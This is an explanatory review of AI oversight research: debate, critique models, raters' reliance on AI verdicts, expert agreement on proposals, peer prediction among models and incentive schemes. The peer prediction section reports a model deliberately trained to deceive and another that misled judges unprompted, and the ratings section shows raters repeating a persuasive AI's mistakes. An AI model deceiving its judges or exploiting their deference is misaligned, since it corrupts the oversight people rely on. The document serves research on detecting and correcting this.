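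Critiques have had mixed results too. According to the same review, CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Some researchers have replaced the human judges as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has weak AI models judge the arguments and uses their verdicts directly as training rewards. Those verdicts could be useful rewards even if the judges seldom revise them, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that weaker AI models don't correct themselves through debate. The paper also cites research in which debate was the most reliable of four oversight methods, although all four became less reliable as the supervised AI grew stronger.

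### Too much trust in AI help, and too little

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing the verdicts of raters paid by the hour with those of three specially trained fact-checkers. The table covers the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident.

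| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) | 70% |

When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it were right less than half the time. Raters who saw only the sources got 21 percent of the sentences wrong even when the AI had found the right answer, so they relied too little on its research.

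A company that measured only agreement would probably choose the wrong kind of help. If raters' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, these figures imply that two raters would agree 57 percent of the time without help, 62 percent with the sources, and 66 percent with both the sources and the AI's verdict. Agreement is highest when raters see the verdict because they repeat the AI's mistakes.

The best form of help also changed over time. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Showing the sources no longer made a significant difference, and showing the verdict with the AI's confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement in unaided accuracy to practice, but raters had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to an average of 13 across the later round's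 experiments. Part of the gain may therefore have come from extra care instead of skill, although some of the later experiments included AI help, which takes time to read.

### How far experts agree

Experts don't always agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals. Nobody knew which proposals would have led to the best research, so the only test of the scores was whether the experts agreed. The experts received professional rates for their time, with no bonus for agreeing with one another.

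Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair. Before discussion, agreement was 53 percent, about the same as chance. After discussion, it was 68 percent among judgments researchers had marked as strongly confident.

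Most of that gain depends on dropping the less confident judgments. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49 percent after discussion, slightly lower than before. Agreement among strongly confident judgments rose from 59 to 68 percent, but these made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. For their final test set, Baig and colleagues kept 92 confident comparisons whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these at 77 percent. A more conventional measure gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs.

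The recorded discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a bonus for careful work might prevent. In 9 percent, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier research. More careful reading wouldn't settle the 23 percent that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work, or the 21 percent that came from different views about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

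A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimates that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubts that this is enough for a considered opinion. The schedule allotted 150 minutes for 15 proposals, which supports the estimate. More reading time might increase agreement among the experts, but it would also cost more.

A bonus for agreement would be very expensive here. Reading two proposals takes about 12 minutes, which costs $12 at an expert rate of $60 an hour. If reading raises the chance of a match from 50 to 53 percent, the bonus has to be $400 to make reading worthwhile. A company could instead ask experts how confident they are and keep only the confident judgments, as Baig and colleagues did. It shouldn't then pay those experts for agreement, because they would have a reason to report confidence only in popular opinions.

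### Peer prediction among AI models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* scores AI models against one another instead of using paid raters. Several models, called participants, write long answers to the same question. Another model, called the expert, can be much weaker than the participants.

1. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer was.
2. It reads a second participant's answer and makes a new estimate.
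3. The second participant earns the logarithm of the new estimate minus the logarithm of the old one.
4. The participants swap roles until each has helped to predict all the others. Developers can then train a model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones.

If reading an answer raises the estimate from one in eight to one in four, its writer earns log 2, or about 0.69 points. If it lowers the estimate from one in eight to one in sixteen, the writer loses the same amount. The idea is that someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who can't solve it is little help in predicting a correct solution.

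When all the models start with the same beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any model more. The approximate guarantee for models with different starting beliefs holds if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L)/ε + A/δ).

In the formula, I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far the models' starting beliefs differ, and A is the number of possible answers. The largest gain from lying that the designer will accept is ε, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The main experiments used far fewer models, often four participants and one expert, so this guarantee can't explain their results.

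The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Retraining it on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

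Peer prediction detected deception more easily when the gap in size was larger. It worked well with gaps of over 100 times, while ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers compare the expert to a juror, who is misled more by a lying witness when the juror can't solve the case alone, so the lie makes the juror's predictions much worse. They found a similar pattern with the misleading reading model from Wen and colleagues' study, which nobody had instructed to deceive.

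The scores are less reliable for individual answers. Their correlation with correctness peaked at 0.19, for an expert with half a billion parameters, and was negative for the two largest experts. An ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when no strong enough judge is available.

When the researchers averaged over whole subjects, the correlation with accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. People would still have to judge much of the work in subjects where facts are scattered or opinions differ.

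The method also needs enough honest participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Honest models that share a misconception could cause similar trouble, because their answers would help to predict one another. People therefore have to choose the participants and keep checking the scores on questions with known answers. The researchers suggest testing possible experts on a small set of such questions.

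Cost is a strong argument for the method. Scoring two models on 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, which costs at most $160 at $2 an hour. Paying people $2 per check would cost $74,000 for one answer to each question. Half of the savings would give the company more than $36,000 to pay experts to write and check known answers.

### Better help or better pay?

Jain and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 percent right. Their figures are for the same 280 difficult sentences.

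| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |

The sources raised accuracy by six points, and the bonus made no significant difference with or without them. This supports Tabarrok's advice to make good information easier to get before adjusting the voting rules. Wen and colleagues' study also supports it, because judges who were paid for correct verdicts were still misled by convincing mistakes.

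The bonus may have been a weak incentive, though. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time would reach 80 percent over 36 sentences only about one time in ten, so many raters may have given up on it. Among raters without help, those offered the bonus were more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong, scoring 67.1 percent against 61.4 percent. That difference is only just significant and is one of several comparisons, but these were the harder sentences, where extra effort had the most room to help.

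Those who favour better incentives reply that raters won't use help unless they have a reason to. If a company pays a bonus for correct answers, checking raises a rater's expected pay by the bonus times (a − 0.5), where a is again the chance of being right after checking. If a is 60 percent and a check costs the rater $2, the bonus must be at least $20 to cover that cost. If better sources raise a to 80 percent, $6.67 is enough. With no bonus, the gain is zero however good the sources are. Sophie Bridgers, commenting on the post she wrote with colleagues, similarly suggests incentives that encourage reflection over snap judgments.

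Two experiments tried more precise incentives. In one, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people classified distorted pictures with advice from an AI. One group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen to work it out themselves when the AI's confidence was low. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time on these low-confidence pictures, following it earns an average of 1.8 pence, while working out the answer earns 4.5 pence even for someone who is right only half the time. A company could use the same rule to discourage raters from copying its own AI assistant, but it couldn't tell whether they had asked a different one.

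*Confirmation bias* (2025) offered some raters a bonus for a good checking method. People on Prolific checked an AI assistant's answers and explained how they did it. The researchers told one group that a second AI would imitate their method on new questions, and that they would get £6 if this raised its accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Such a bonus still requires questions with known answers, but the company could then try the successful methods on questions whose answers it doesn't know.

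Jain and colleagues paid their raters by the hour, including time spent reading the sources, so the raters had one reason to use the sources even without a bonus. Paying per sentence would have given them a reason to skip the sources.
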